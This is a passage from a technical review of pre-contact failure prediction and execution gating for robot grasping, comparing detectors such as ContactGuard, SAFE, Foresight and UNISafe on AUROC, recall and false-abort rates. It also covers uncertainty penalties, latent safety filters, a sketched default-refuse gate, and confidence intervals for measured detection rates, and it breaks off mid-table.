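| Cup | 22 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 88.0% | 8.0% | 0.960 |
| Box | 22 of 22 | 7 of 28 | 100% | 25.0% | 0.966 |
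| Pencil | 19 of 22 | 3 of 28 | 86.4% | 10.7% | 0.930 |
| Towel | 19 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 76.0% | 4.0% | 0.904 |

Across all four tasks, the gate flagged 82 of the 94 grasps that failed and 13 of the 106 that succeeded. Without the gate, 53% of attempts succeeded. If the robot had stopped at every alarm, it would have carried out 105 grasps, of which 93 (89%) would have succeeded, and left the other 95 undone.

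The box and the towel show opposite errors. The box threshold was low enough to catch every failure, but it also stopped a quarter of the good grasps. The towel threshold stopped only one good grasp and missed six failures. (The paper's discussion says that the towel had the highest false-abort rate, but its table of counts shows the lowest.)

Only flagged attempts included a five-second pause, after which the arm had to start again from rest. The pause could have changed some outcomes, for example if a swaying towel settled during it. The effect is probably small because the gripper hadn't closed yet, but pausing in every attempt would have removed this doubt.

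### What the rollout adds

A gate could score well by recognising scenes in which grasps often fail, without predicting anything. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of classifier on the current latent alone, before any rollout, and another on the current latent and the proposed actions. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Input to the classifier | Cup | Box | Pencil | Towel |
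|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current latent | 0.829 | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.862 |
| Current latent and proposed actions | 0.875 | 0.963 | 0.833 | 0.898 |
| Predicted latent | 0.960 | 0.966 | 0.930 | 0.904 |

The current latent alone ranks attempts fairly well, so part of the risk is detectable before the grasp. The rollout ranks them better in every task, but compared with the classifier that also receives the actions, it is clearly better only for the cup and the pencil. For the box and the towel, the two rank attempts almost equally well, although the rollout did better at the chosen thresholds. It detected 19 towel failures, compared with 13 for the classifier.

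A linear classifier has difficulty combining a scene with an action. Suppose a grasp works when the gripper's target x is within 10 mm of the cup's position c. A linear score such as αx + βc + b can rise or fall as the target moves right, but it can't be low only where x and c match. A nonlinear classifier can represent the match but needs enough examples to learn it, and the nonlinear classifiers in this study gave unstable results. The world model can learn from unlabelled recordings how scenes and actions combine, which leaves the classifier a simpler problem.

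To check whether the gate depends on the particular action, the researchers shuffled the action chunks between attempts in held-out recordings, so that the world model received the wrong actions. The AUROC dropped to between 0.48 and 0.54 on all four tasks. For the pencil in the same recordings, the rollout with the correct actions did only slightly better than the current latent, at 0.845 compared with 0.829.

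A more direct test kept the images from successful attempts and replaced only the action chunk with one from a failed attempt at the same task. The average predicted failure probability rose by 0.25 for the cup, 0.33 for the box, 0.56 for the pencil and 0.65 for the towel. Zheng and colleagues' current-latent classifier would show no change in this test because it does not use the action.

This result rules out a gate that uses only the scene. It doesn't prove that the gate correctly predicts what the new action would do, because the robot never carried out the swapped actions. The gate may be responding only to a mismatch between the scene and a chunk recorded with the cup in another place. Swapping in chunks from other successful attempts would help separate the two explanations, because those chunks would also be mismatched but wouldn't come from failures.

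### Why an imperfect prediction can be enough

A world model can predict a latent quite badly and still support a good classifier. If z is the latent that really follows the action and e is the prediction error, the classifier's weighted sum is

w · (z + e) + b = (w · z + b) + w · e

Only the part of the error along w changes the verdict. Even a large error in the table's colour or a distant object's position may not affect it.

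Suppose a latent has 400 numbers, and failures lie 1 unit away from successes along w. If the prediction error is 5 units long and points in a random direction, its typical component along w is 5/√400, or 0.25 units. If this error were the only source of overlap between the two groups, the AUROC would be about 0.998, even though the error is five times as long as the distance between them.

The classifier can also correct for errors the model makes every time, because it trains on predicted latents rather than real ones. If the model always places the cup too low after a successful lift, the classifier learns to associate that position with success.

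Even an impossible prediction can be informative. Just as training on squared error can produce a cup floating at 7 cm, it can produce a latent that is an average of two outcomes:

ẑ = 0.7 · z_lift + 0.3 · z_miss

This latent may not correspond to any real scene, but the classifier's weighted sum for it lies 30% of the way from the lift value to the miss value. A prediction that a person would reject as physically impossible can therefore help the classifier estimate risk. ContactGuard's world model trains on this kind of squared error, so it may benefit from the effect.

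### What the classifier cannot recover

Contact errors are often harder for the classifier to handle than random ones. If the model predicts a lift when the gripper will miss, the error shifts the predicted latent from that of a miss towards that of a lift, along the same direction the classifier uses to tell them apart. Adjusting the threshold can compensate if every missed grasp shifts partway by a similar amount. But if some misses have the same predicted latent as a real lift, no classifier can separate them, because it must give identical inputs the same score.

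If 20% of failures are indistinguishable from successes and the rest separate perfectly, the AUROC is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

Recall then can't exceed 80% unless the gate also stops some good grasps. The towel results (AUROC 0.904, recall 76%) look similar, but ordinary noise in the scores could also produce them.

Information about contact can disappear at several points. The encoder compresses each image with no information about which details determine whether a grasp succeeds. Averaging over three cameras then shrinks a clue visible to only one of them to a third of its size. The extra views still helped. With three cameras, the gate caught 19 of the 25 towel failures and 19 of the 22 pencil failures, compared with 16 and 15 with one camera.

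Adding other sensors doesn't guarantee an improvement. The researchers gave a single-camera version the robot's joint positions and efforts, which might have provided information about force. AUROC on held-out recordings fell in all four tasks, and in the cup task it fell from 0.920 to 0.660. The researchers suspect that with so little labelled data, the classifier learned shortcuts from the robot's posture.

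### What other detectors observe

Most failure detectors score a whole run, whereas ContactGuard scores a single grasp. The detectors also differ in what they observe and whether they need examples of failure.

| Detector | What it scores | Outcomes it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| ContactGuard | Predicted latent just after the planned closure | Success or failure of each grasp |
| SAFE | The policy's internal features | Success or failure of each run |
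| FAIL-Detect | The policy's observations and proposed actions | Successful runs only |
| FIPER | Unusual observations and uncertain actions | No failures |
| Sirius-Fleet | Predicted future latents | Normal runs and failures |
| Foresight | Sequence of latents predicted under each action chunk | Success or failure of each run |

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns from successful runs alone and raises an alarm when a new run differs from them. Its average best balanced accuracy in simulation was about 76%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures the detector catches and the share of successful runs it lets through, so guessing gives 50%.

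An unusual grasp does not necessarily fail, though. When Zheng and colleagues applied FAIL-Detect at the moment before closure, its AUROC was 0.840 for the cup but 0.284 for the box, which means that a successful grasp of the box usually received a higher risk score than a failed one. Reversing the score would raise the box AUROC to 0.716, but an engineer would need labelled failures to know to reverse it.

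FIPER, the detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tries to avoid this confusion by requiring both a series of unfamiliar observations and high uncertainty about what the policy should do next. An unfamiliar tablecloth alone should therefore cause fewer false alarms. But if the policy confidently closes the gripper beside a familiar cup, both signs of failure may be absent. The researchers tested FIPER only with policies trained for a single task.

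Sirius-Fleet, presented in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), uses one world model to monitor several robots doing different tasks. The model predicts future latents from the current state. *SAFE* (2025) classes Sirius-Fleet both as a detector of unfamiliar situations and as a detector that learns from labelled failures.

SAFE predicts failure without a world model, using the internal features of a vision-language-action policy, which turns images and an instruction into actions. It learns which features accompany failure. Because the policy already calculates these features, SAFE adds less than a millisecond. In simulation, one version had an average AUROC of 0.81 on tasks from its training data and 0.78 on new tasks, so much of what it learned carried over. Its drawback is that, unlike ContactGuard, it requires access to the policy's internals.

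Just before closure, SAFE's AUROC ranged from 0.763 for the pencil to 0.899 for the box, below ContactGuard's on all four tasks. This is evidence for using the predicted outcome at that moment, but weaker evidence about the two methods in general, because SAFE was designed for a different kind of policy and for evidence that builds up over a run.

### Scores that may come from recognising the task

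*Foresight* is closest to ContactGuard in what it observes. It uses the action-conditioned model from *V-JEPA 2* to predict a latent for each proposed chunk of actions, then passes the sequence of predictions to a network that estimates whether the run will fail. On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated tasks, it had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.91 for the better version of SAFE.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. The policy succeeded in all 50 attempts at putting cream cheese and butter in a basket, but in only one of 50 at putting two coffee pots on a stove. Based on the published counts, a detector that only identified the task and used its usual failure rate would have an AUROC of about 0.86, even though it couldn't distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task. ContactGuard's figures avoid this problem because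 the researchers calculated them separately for each task.

The results on BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of long household tasks, are more informative because each task has 50 successes and 50 failures, so a detector that only recognised the task would get an AUROC of 0.5. Foresight scored 0.76, SAFE 0.72 and FAIL-Detect 0.54. On real robots, Foresight scored between 0.79 and 0.93, depending on the policy and the arm.

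The detector's training labels are coarse because every moment in a failed run is labeled a failure. If a robot drops a book two thirds of the way through, the detector learns to give high scores to the first two thirds of the run, even if nothing had gone wrong yet. Labels for individual grasps are cleaner, but somebody has to find each grasp and judge its outcome.

A detector can also learn failures that are specific to one policy. When the researchers trained Foresight on runs with the policy π0.5 and tested it on runs with ACT, the AUROC was 0.94. When they trained it on ACT and tested it on π0.5, the AUROC was 0.56. They suggest the results differ because π0.5 sometimes recovers from mistakes. After failing to pick up a toy lion, it may pick up a banana and then return for the lion, while ACT tends to fail the task after the same mistake. A detector trained on ACT would therefore learn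 that a missed grasp means a failed task.

### Uncertainty before a dropped cable

A world model's uncertainty can also signal a failure. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, a 2026 study, a technician more than 7,000 miles away steered a real robot's two arms as they handled cables in a data centre. Karcini and colleagues describe the study as showing that calibrated uncertainty in a model's latents can detect errors by a vision-language-action policy, but the real robot did not run such a policy. The study's simulated tests did use an autonomous policy to push a block, and the paper lists fully autonomous policies as future work.

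The researchers trained the world model only on normal runs. It predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the next latent, and the uncertainty score is the average of the standard deviations. The researchers smoothed this score, took its highest value in each run, and used conformal prediction on other normal runs to set the alarm threshold. "Calibrated" here refers to this threshold and doesn't mean the score is a probability of failure.

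Averaged over 32 ways of dividing the normal runs, the method correctly identified 95.1% of failures and 87.9% of normal runs. The test set contained only nine failures and seven normal runs, so these percentages could change considerably with more data. A second score, the difference between the predicted and the observed next state, identified 87.5% of failures.

In one recording, the uncertainty rose quickly before the robot dropped a cable, while the gripper was visibly still holding it. It had also risen during three earlier grab attempts that the operator broke off, none of which was a failure. The researchers attribute those increases to the small number of grab attempts in the training data. A robot that stopped whenever the uncertainty rose would therefore also interrupt harmless actions.

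### Warning before contact or detection after it

A detector can serve as an execution gate only if its score is useful before contact. At that point it has to predict failure from the scene and the proposed action, because the outcome hasn't happened yet. Failure is easier to detect after contact, when the cameras may show an empty gripper or a fallen cup, but by then the robot may already have disturbed or damaged something.

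Published scores often combine warnings given before a failure with detections made after it. *SAFE* and *Foresight* calculate AUROC from the highest failure score in the whole run, so a detector gets full credit even if its score rises only after the object has dropped. The cable study also uses the highest score in each run, so its 95.1% is not a rate of advance warnings.

In two of SAFE's simulated runs, the robot missed the object and moved on to the placing step before the alarm. In a run on a real arm, the alarm came after the object had slipped from the gripper. These alarms came too late to prevent the failed grasps, but they could still prevent further mistakes. *SAFE* also compares its alarms with when people judged that the runs had gone wrong, and reports that some alarms may have come before then.

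Average detection time can also hide the difference, because *SAFE* reports it as a share of the whole run. Suppose a run lasts 20 seconds and the fingers miss the cup after 5. An alarm at 8 seconds has a detection time of 0.4, which seems early but is three seconds too late to prevent the miss. The useful figure for a gate is the share of failures that the detector flags before the contact.

ContactGuard's 200 live attempts measure failure prediction before contact more directly than the other tests do, since every verdict comes before the fingers close. But "before contact" here means before the fingers' planned closure. An open finger can knock the cup over during the approach, possibly before the gate has run, and a push may involve no closure at all. Zheng and colleagues measured how good the verdicts were once the gate had started, not how reliably the trigger finds every dangerous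 contact. A robot that pushes, pours or inserts objects would need another trigger for each of these actions, and new labelled attempts to train the classifier.

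## Permitting, shortening, replacing or refusing an action

ContactGuard responds to every alarm by stopping the arm before the fingers close. A robot can instead prefer plans with less uncertain predictions, carry out fewer actions before its next observation, or replace the proposed action with a safer one. Stopping is the strictest response, and in some situations it causes an accident.

### Preferring less uncertain plans

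A planner can subtract a penalty from the score of an uncertain plan. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the general formula:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here r is the predicted reward for action a in state s, u is the model's uncertainty, and λ is a weight the engineer chooses. Suppose a robot can grasp a cup by the rim or by the handle.

| Grasp | Reward | Uncertainty | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
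|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rim | 10 | 3 | 8.5 | 7 |
| Handle | 8 | 0.5 | 7.75 | 7.5 |

The planner picks the rim at the lower weight and the handle at the higher one. Its choice switches at λ = 0.8, where both grasps score 7.6.

Researchers developed this kind of penalty for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error inside a model built from existing recordings, without testing anything on the real robot. Without a penalty, the policy tends to learn actions that work only because of the model's mistakes. *MOPO* (2020) subtracts the penalty from the reward and includes a proof that the learned policy will do about as well as any policy that keeps to states with low enough uncertainty. The proof assumes that the uncertainty estimate u is large wherever the model is badly wrong, which may not hold for an ensemble whose members share a gap in their training data.

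*MOReL* (2020) uses a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it compares the predictions of every pair of models in an ensemble. If the largest difference exceeds a threshold, the imagined run enters a state called HALT, which has a negative reward and no way out. HALT applies only to imagined runs during training, so it doesn't stop a real arm. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the HALT state is missing from the researchers' own code, so the method they ran may differ from the one they described.

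The penalty has since worked on real robots. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, trained walking policies for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and the Unitree G1 humanoid. For ANYmal D, their world model predicts the robot's motion, such as its joint angles and speeds, rather than camera images. Five output heads on a shared network each predict the next observation, and u is the variance between their predictions. The policy is trained in 100-step rollouts, each covering two seconds.

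When the penalty's weight was small, the policy earned high rewards in the model but was unreliable outside it. When the weight was large, the robot often stood still or made small, useless movements. A weight of 1 avoided both problems, but Li and colleagues warn that engineers may have to adjust it for each task. In simulated walking tasks, methods without a penalty led to falls and collisions. On hardware, ETH Zurich's project page reports performance comparable to strong policies trained by trial and error in a conventional simulator, and better performance once the training data included some real recordings.

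The real recordings were about an hour of competent walking, with no falls or collisions. The penalty helped by keeping the new policy close to this behaviour. A robot that has to grasp an unfamiliar cup can't stay so close to its recordings, and the arm task in the simulated comparison only required reaching a target.

#### Why a penalty doesn't forbid anything

A high enough predicted reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. If a third way to grasp the cup had a predicted reward of 20 and an uncertainty of 10, it would score 10 at λ = 1 and beat the other two, although it is by far the most uncertain. A falsely predicted success can easily have a reward this high. The planner also picks the highest-scoring plan even when every plan scores below zero, unless the engineer adds a rule that lets it choose none.

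Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, tested a penalised policy on a simulated Franka arm. The arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The policy, trained offline with a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, failed in 63% of runs, and in 95% when the researchers varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. A policy trained without the penalty did nothing useful, so the penalty helped, but not nearly enough. The researchers report only one value of λ, and another might have worked better.

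### Committing to fewer actions

A policy that proposes a long chunk of actions usually executes a fixed number of them before it plans again. Executing fewer lets the robot correct errors earlier but requires more slow planning calls. In *When to Trust Imagination*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied this number according to how the execution was going. They used a world action model, which proposes up to 64 actions and predicts the images that should follow.

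A small network called FFDC checks the plan while the robot moves. It receives the latest real image, the images that the model predicted for the moments just before and after it, the next planned actions and the instruction. It uses these to calculate a confidence e between 0 and 1. If e is at least 0.5, the robot continues with the current chunk of planned actions. Otherwise, the system discards the remaining actions and plans again from the latest image. The robot therefore follows each chunk until e first falls below 0.5 or the actions run out, with no execution length set in advance.

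In a simulated mug-hanging task, the robot executed one full chunk of actions, abandoned the second after 32 actions when confidence dropped, and finished with six actions from a third. When it continued despite the drop, it failed.

FFDC was trained on successful runs and demonstrations, as well as failed runs and altered actions, such as reversed gripper commands. Each check takes 0.015 seconds on a data-centre graphics card because FFDC reuses the numbers the large model stored while planning. A rival method, which reruns the large model each time, takes 1.9 seconds per check.

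The table shows results for 50 simulated RoboTwin tasks in randomised scenes, with 100 runs per task, and for six real tasks on a two-armed Unitree G1D.

| Actions executed per plan | Simulated success | Simulated time | Real success | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 16 (original model) | 85.66% | 24.5 s | 65.83% | 84.42 s |
| Always 64 | 87.40% | 13.7 s | 61.67% | 38.77 s |
| Up to 64, with FFDC | 88.20% | 16.2 s | 75.00% | 41.10 s |

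The time saved comes from the longer chunks, because the version that always executes 64 actions is even faster. With the check, the success rate is 0.8 points higher in simulation, which could be chance, and 13.3 points higher on the real robot (last two rows). The real-robot success rates for individual tasks are all multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 runs per task. That would mean 90 successes in 120 runs with the check and 74 in 120 without it. A difference that large is probably real, but the sample is small.

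A simpler check is to replan whenever the real image differs too much from the predicted one. Wang and colleagues tried two versions, and both did worse in simulation (85.4% and 85.1%) than executing all 64 actions without checking. Some mismatches are harmless, while a small change in a finger's position can ruin the next action. FFDC also needs all its inputs. On the five hardest simulated tasks, success fell from 76.4% to 71.6% without the predicted images and to 72.4% without the real one, both below the 74.0% achieved by executing 64 actions with no check.

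FFDC's score predicted the final outcome of a run with an AUROC of 0.786. When the score was low enough to trigger a new plan, matching runs without the check failed 77.8% of the time, compared with 31.6% when it was high enough to continue. These figures combine several tasks, so the AUROC may partly reflect differences in difficulty between tasks.

Executing a shorter part of the plan before checking again limits the damage after an error. If the fingers close on air, the robot can plan another grasp without first completing the lift and the placing movement. But comparing predicted images with real ones often reveals the error too late to prevent a bad first contact. Suppose the model correctly predicts the gripper's path to a point 2 cm beside the rim, then falsely predicts a grasp there. The real images match the prediction until the fingers close or hit the cup. If the gripper moves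 at 10 cm a second and the robot checks five times a second, the gripper can push the cup up to 2 cm before the next check.

FFDC can stop an approach that has visibly drifted. It might also detect from the scene and the planned actions that a grasp will miss, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure how often it does so before contact.

### Replacing the action

A safety filter lets the policy act until its next action would lead to danger, then substitutes a safer one. A latent safety filter makes this decision using a world model's latents. *AnySafe* (2025) describes the latent filter's two parts. A value function measures how close the robot is to a failure it can't avoid, and a fallback policy steers the robot away from failure.

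The value function comes from reachability analysis, a method for finding the states from which failure is unavoidable. Let ℓ(z) be a safety margin that is negative when latent z represents a failure and positive otherwise. Then

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted next latent under action a. If the present margin is 0.8 and the best available action leads to a value of 0.3, V is 0.3. If every action leads to a negative value, V is negative even though nothing has gone wrong yet. The formula keeps the worst margin along the path, so a later success can't make up for a dropped block, as it could in a sum of rewards.

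For example, Seo and colleagues simulated a car that always drives at 1 m/s and can turn by at most 1.25 radians a second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 m. If the car heads straight for the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m, it must start turning about half a metre before the edge. If it starts any later, it is certain to crash, so V is negative while the car is still on open ground.

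A filter that learns inside a world model can inherit the model's false predictions. In one case, the recordings never showed the car entering a forbidden area. When the model predicted a path into that area, the predicted car suddenly jumped to a safe place. A filter that relied on this hallucinated state would have allowed the car to drive in.

#### How UNISafe treats unfamiliar predictions

Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, counts an unfamiliar prediction as a failure in its own right. They build it in five steps:

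1. A world model learns from recordings with a label at each moment for whether a failure is visible. A classifier that learns along with it supplies the margin ℓ(z).
2. An ensemble of five small networks learns to predict the next latent from the current latent and the action. Their disagreement, u, leaves out the variation that each network attributes to chance.
3. Conformal prediction on held-out recordings sets a threshold ε that most familiar steps stay below.
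4. A stricter margin, ℓ̃ = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}, replaces the original. The constant κ is positive, so ℓ̃ is negative for a known failure and also whenever u exceeds ε.
5. Reinforcement learning in imagined rollouts produces the value function and the fallback policy for this stricter margin.

When the robot runs, the filter examines the policy's proposed action a and substitutes the fallback action if

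u(z, a) > ε or V(z′) ≤ δ

where δ is a small safety allowance. Otherwise the policy's action goes ahead unchanged.

The uncertainty has to depend on the action as well as the state. When the model wrongly predicts that the car jumps to safety, the predicted latent is familiar, so a test of that latent alone can't detect the error. In the car tests, the value function based on latent familiarity had a balanced accuracy of 77%, compared with 94% for the one based on UNISafe's disagreement between predictions.

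#### Results on blocks and a Jenga tower

The researchers applied UNISafe to several policies in the three-block task. Dreamer had learned by trial and error in the simulator, and the diffusion policy by imitating 200 safe demonstrations. The middle column gives results for a filter that uses only known failures and ignores uncertainty. "Altered blocks" vary in size, weight and friction.

| Policy | Failures, no filter | Failures, known hazards only | Failures, UNISafe | Unfinished, UNISafe |
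|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 41% | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Dreamer, altered blocks | 52% | 49% | 22% | 14% |
| Diffusion | 44% | 51% | 15% | 28% |
| Diffusion, altered blocks | 58% | 62% | 31% | 31% |
| Penalised policy | 63% | not tested | 26% | 33% |
| Penalised policy, altered blocks | 95% | not tested | 36% | 23% |

UNISafe reduced failures in every row, and by much more than the filter that ignored uncertainty. That filter made the diffusion policy slightly worse. UNISafe also reduced failures for the policy that had already learned with an uncertainty penalty, so UNISafe and the penalty aren't interchangeable. Between 15% and 36% of runs still failed with UNISafe.

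Many of the prevented failures became unfinished runs instead of successes. For the diffusion policy with ordinary blocks, failures fell by 29 percentage points, but safe successes rose only from 52% to 57%. UNISafe also replaced about 38% of Dreamer's actions, while the filter that ignored uncertainty replaced 7%.

The benefit of adding uncertainty depends on how many dangerous situations the recordings contain. In the car test, adding uncertainty raised the value function's balanced accuracy from 84% to 93% when the recordings included 1,000 expert drives and 50 random ones. With 500 random drives, the value function reached 97% with or without uncertainty.

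In the physical test, a Franka arm had to take a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The model learned from 720 recordings: 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements that touched nothing. The researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had previously brought the tower down. The tower fell in 8% of replays (4 of 50) with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter that ignored uncertainty, even though the researchers had given that filter a stricter value threshold to make the comparison fairer.

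This is strong evidence that the uncertainty measure helps on a real arm, at least for this tower. The blocks kept the same arrangement as in training, apart from small shifts. All 50 sequences were bad, so the test gives no false-abort rate. Replaying also makes prevention somewhat easier. Each command moves the gripper relative to its current position, so once the filter changes one action, the later commands start from a different place and may miss the tower. But the weaker filter also changed some actions, so this effect can't explain the whole difference.

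### What the filter's guarantee assumes

UNISafe's mathematical guarantee covers only false alarms in familiar conditions. For the Jenga tower, the researchers set the threshold ε from 30 held-out recordings. There is then at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of the steps in a new recording from the same source stay below ε. The guarantee doesn't limit how many dangerous predictions stay below ε, and Seo and colleagues state that the filter doesn't guarantee zero failures.

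A positive value of V means that a safe action exists according to the learned model. This holds in reality only if the model is right wherever the ensemble agrees and the value function, which reinforcement learning only approximates, is accurate. If all five networks confidently predict that the tower will stand, u is low, and the filter may let the policy pull out the wrong block. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the model can be wrong even in familiar situations. They also assume that the robot starts from a safe, familiar state and that nothing unexpected disturbs the scene.

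Chance is a further gap. The filter aims at the expected outcome, so it may accept a grip that usually holds but sometimes slips.

The latent can also lack information the filter needs. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share one latent, which forces the filter to treat them alike. If nine safe states and one unsafe state share a latent, the filter must block all ten or allow all ten. A classifier added after the world model is trained can't recover information the encoder has discarded. UNISafe trains its encoder and failure classifier together, which encourages the latent to keep details relevant to safety, but only for the labeled failures. *AnySafe* lets the user specify at runtime what to avoid by supplying an image of it.

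*When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses model errors more directly. It compares each predicted latent with the one inferred from the next real observation, and uses recent errors to estimate how far off the next prediction could be. The filter then acts on the lowest safety value within that range, so it becomes more cautious after the model has been wrong. But like FFDC, it needs to observe an error first, so if the model has predicted an approach accurately, the filter will add little caution just before a hallucinated grasp.

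### Stopping, looking again or asking a person

A fallback action may be as uncertain as the action it replaces. Seo and colleagues therefore describe a version of UNISafe in which the robot halts and asks for human help if u exceeds ε for the fallback action too. In the Jenga task, images very unlike the training data triggered a halt, but a block in a new colour didn't, because the predictions remained reliable. The paper shows examples of these halts but doesn't report how often the robot halted correctly.

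Stopping isn't always safe. The simulated car can't stop. A walking robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over, and an arm that freezes while pouring will keep pouring. A cup held slightly too weakly will slide out of the grip even if the arm stays still. A late correction can be dangerous too. With the altered blocks, the filter that ignored uncertainty detected the danger late and then made abrupt movements that caused failures.

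Engineers therefore need to prepare a stop response for each stage of a task. The responses below are suggestions, not tested rules.

| Stage | Possible response to a refusal |
|---|---|
| Empty gripper approaching | Hold still, or back away along the path just travelled |
| Fingers closed, object still on the table | Hold still and don't lift |
| Carrying | Lower the object onto a surface known to be clear |
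| Pouring | Turn the container upright, then hold still |
| Walking | Finish the step and stand |

If the robot refuses before contact, it can usually wait and get another view. Suppose the rim of a cup is hidden and the model gives the grasp a 60% chance of holding. A second camera angle would show either that the fingers are over the rim, which raises the chance to 95%, or that they are beside it, which lowers it to 10%. The first result would occur about 59% of the time, since the two must average to 60%. The second view lets the robot attempt the grasp only when it is likely to hold, though it doesn't improve the grasp itself. It helps much less when the cup is already in full view and the uncertainty comes from the cup being unfamiliar. If the arm has to move to get the view, that movement also needs to be checked.

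A person deciding whether to continue should see the predicted video, the live camera images and the reason for the refusal. The predicted video alone can mislead people, as it did in Xu and colleagues' cup test.

Frequent refusal can leave many tasks unfinished. In the block task with Dreamer, UNISafe failed in 20% of runs and left 8% unfinished. A version that didn't separate disagreement from chance variation failed in 18% and left 28% unfinished. Per 100 runs, this version prevents two more failures but leaves 20 more runs unfinished, so it is the better choice only if a failure is more than ten times as bad as an unfinished run. That may be true for a glass bottle but probably not for a wooden block. With 1,000 starting positions, the two-point difference in failures could also be due to chance. Too many requests for help might also lead an operator to approve them without checking properly.

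### A gate that refuses by default

The pseudocode below combines these responses in one execution gate. It is a synthesis, not a published or tested system.

```
function GATE(image, chunk, stage):
    results = run the required checks for this stage,
              waiting no longer than the deadline

    for each required check:
        if its result is missing
        or arrived after the deadline
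        or belongs to a different image or chunk
        or is not a finite number in the valid range:
            return REFUSE(name of check, "no valid result")

    if the chunk breaks a joint, speed or obstacle limit:
        return REFUSE("robot limit")

    if highest disagreement in the chunk <= epsilon
    and lowest safety value in the chunk > delta
    and predicted contact risk <= risk threshold:
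        return PERMIT(chunk, maximum number of actions)

    fallback = propose a fallback action for this stage
    if fallback passes the same checks, in time:
        return REPLACE(fallback)

    return REFUSE("no acceptable action")

function CONTROL(stage):
    refusals = 0
    while the stage is unfinished:
        image = newest camera image
        chunk = policy(image)
        decision = GATE(image, chunk, stage)

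        if decision is PERMIT:
            execute actions one at a time, up to the maximum
            end early if the execution check is missing,
                late, invalid or below its threshold
        else if decision is REPLACE:
            execute the fallback action, then look again
        else:
            carry out the prepared stop response for this stage
            record the reason
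            refusals = refusals + 1
            if refusals reaches the limit:
                ask a person and wait
            else:
                get another view if a checked movement allows it
```

The gate permits an action only when every required result is present and acceptable. In most programming languages, any greater-than or less-than comparison with an invalid number is false. If the risk calculation fails and returns an invalid number, a gate that stops the action when "risk > threshold" will therefore let it through, but one that permits the action only when "risk <= threshold" will refuse it.

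A late result can be as misleading as a missing one. UNISafe takes up to a tenth of a second on a desktop computer to calculate a latent and its uncertainty. A cup that someone is sliding along the table at 20 cm a second moves 2 cm in that time, enough to make a good grasp miss. Each result must therefore belong to the current image and chunk, and the deadline should be shorter when objects are moving.

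The prepared stop response doesn't use the world model, so it still works when the model's output is missing or invalid. The limit on refusals prevents the policy from submitting slightly different versions of a bad grasp until one passes.

The gate program can also crash, so the motor controller should require a new permission at short, fixed intervals and start the prepared stop response on its own if none arrives.

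## What measured detection rates justify

Before relying on an execution gate, an engineer needs to know how often it permits bad grasps. The 200 live attempts with ContactGuard are a good place to start, because Zheng and colleagues recorded how each grasp ended even when the gate had raised an alarm. But each task produced only 22 to 25 failures, so chance could have shifted the measured detection rates considerably.

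### How much 25 failures can establish

The gate caught 22 of the 25 cup grasps that failed, or 88%. Another 25 failures might have given 20 or 24. A 95% confidence interval puts a range on this. It comes from a procedure whose ranges contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated trials. If p̂ is the measured share, n is the number of failures and z is 1.96, the Wilson formula gives the two ends:

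(p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The gate's detection rate, 22 of 25, has an interval from 70% to 96%, so its true miss rate could be as low as 4% or as high as 30%. The false-abort rate, 2 of 25, has an interval from 2% to 25%.

The box gate caught all 22 failures, but at 95% confidence this shows only that its miss rate is below about 13%. A gate with miss rate m catches 22 failures in a row with probability (1 − m)²², which falls to 5% when m is 12.7%. Even this bound is slightly optimistic, because the box had the best recall of four tasks. If all four gates had a true miss rate of 12.7%, at least one would still get a perfect score about 16% of the time.

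The same calculation gives the number of failures a gate must catch, without a single miss, to support a stricter claim.

| Miss rate to rule out | Failures needed | Attempts if half fail | Attempts if 2% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 58 | 1,450 |
| 5% | 59 | 118 | 2,950 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 14,950 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 149,750 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 99% of failures requires 299 failures with no misses, or 473 with one miss. If 2% of grasps fail, collecting 299 failures takes about 14,950 attempts, or more than ten days of continuous running at one grasp a minute. Engineers must collect a new set each time they retrain the model or move the threshold. They can collect failures faster by altering good actions until they fail, as Xu and colleagues did, but the recall measured on those failures applies to the policy's own failures only if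 the two kinds are similar.

Pooling the four tasks narrows the interval. The gates caught 82 of 94 failures, which gives an interval of 79% to 93%, but that describes this particular mix of cup, box, pencil and towel. Recall varied from 76% to 100% across the four, so for predicting how well the gates would catch failures with a wine glass, the sample is closer to four objects than to 94 grasps.

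### When failures are rare

Half of the cup grasps in the trial failed. A robot in regular use should do much better, and this changes what an alarm means. If f is the share of grasps that would fail, r the recall and a the false-abort rate, then

P(failure | alarm) = r·f / (r·f + a·(1 − f))

The table applies the cup gate's measured rates to 1,000 attempts.

| Grasps that would fail | Correct aborts | False aborts | Misses | Alarms that are correct |
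|---|---|---|---|---|
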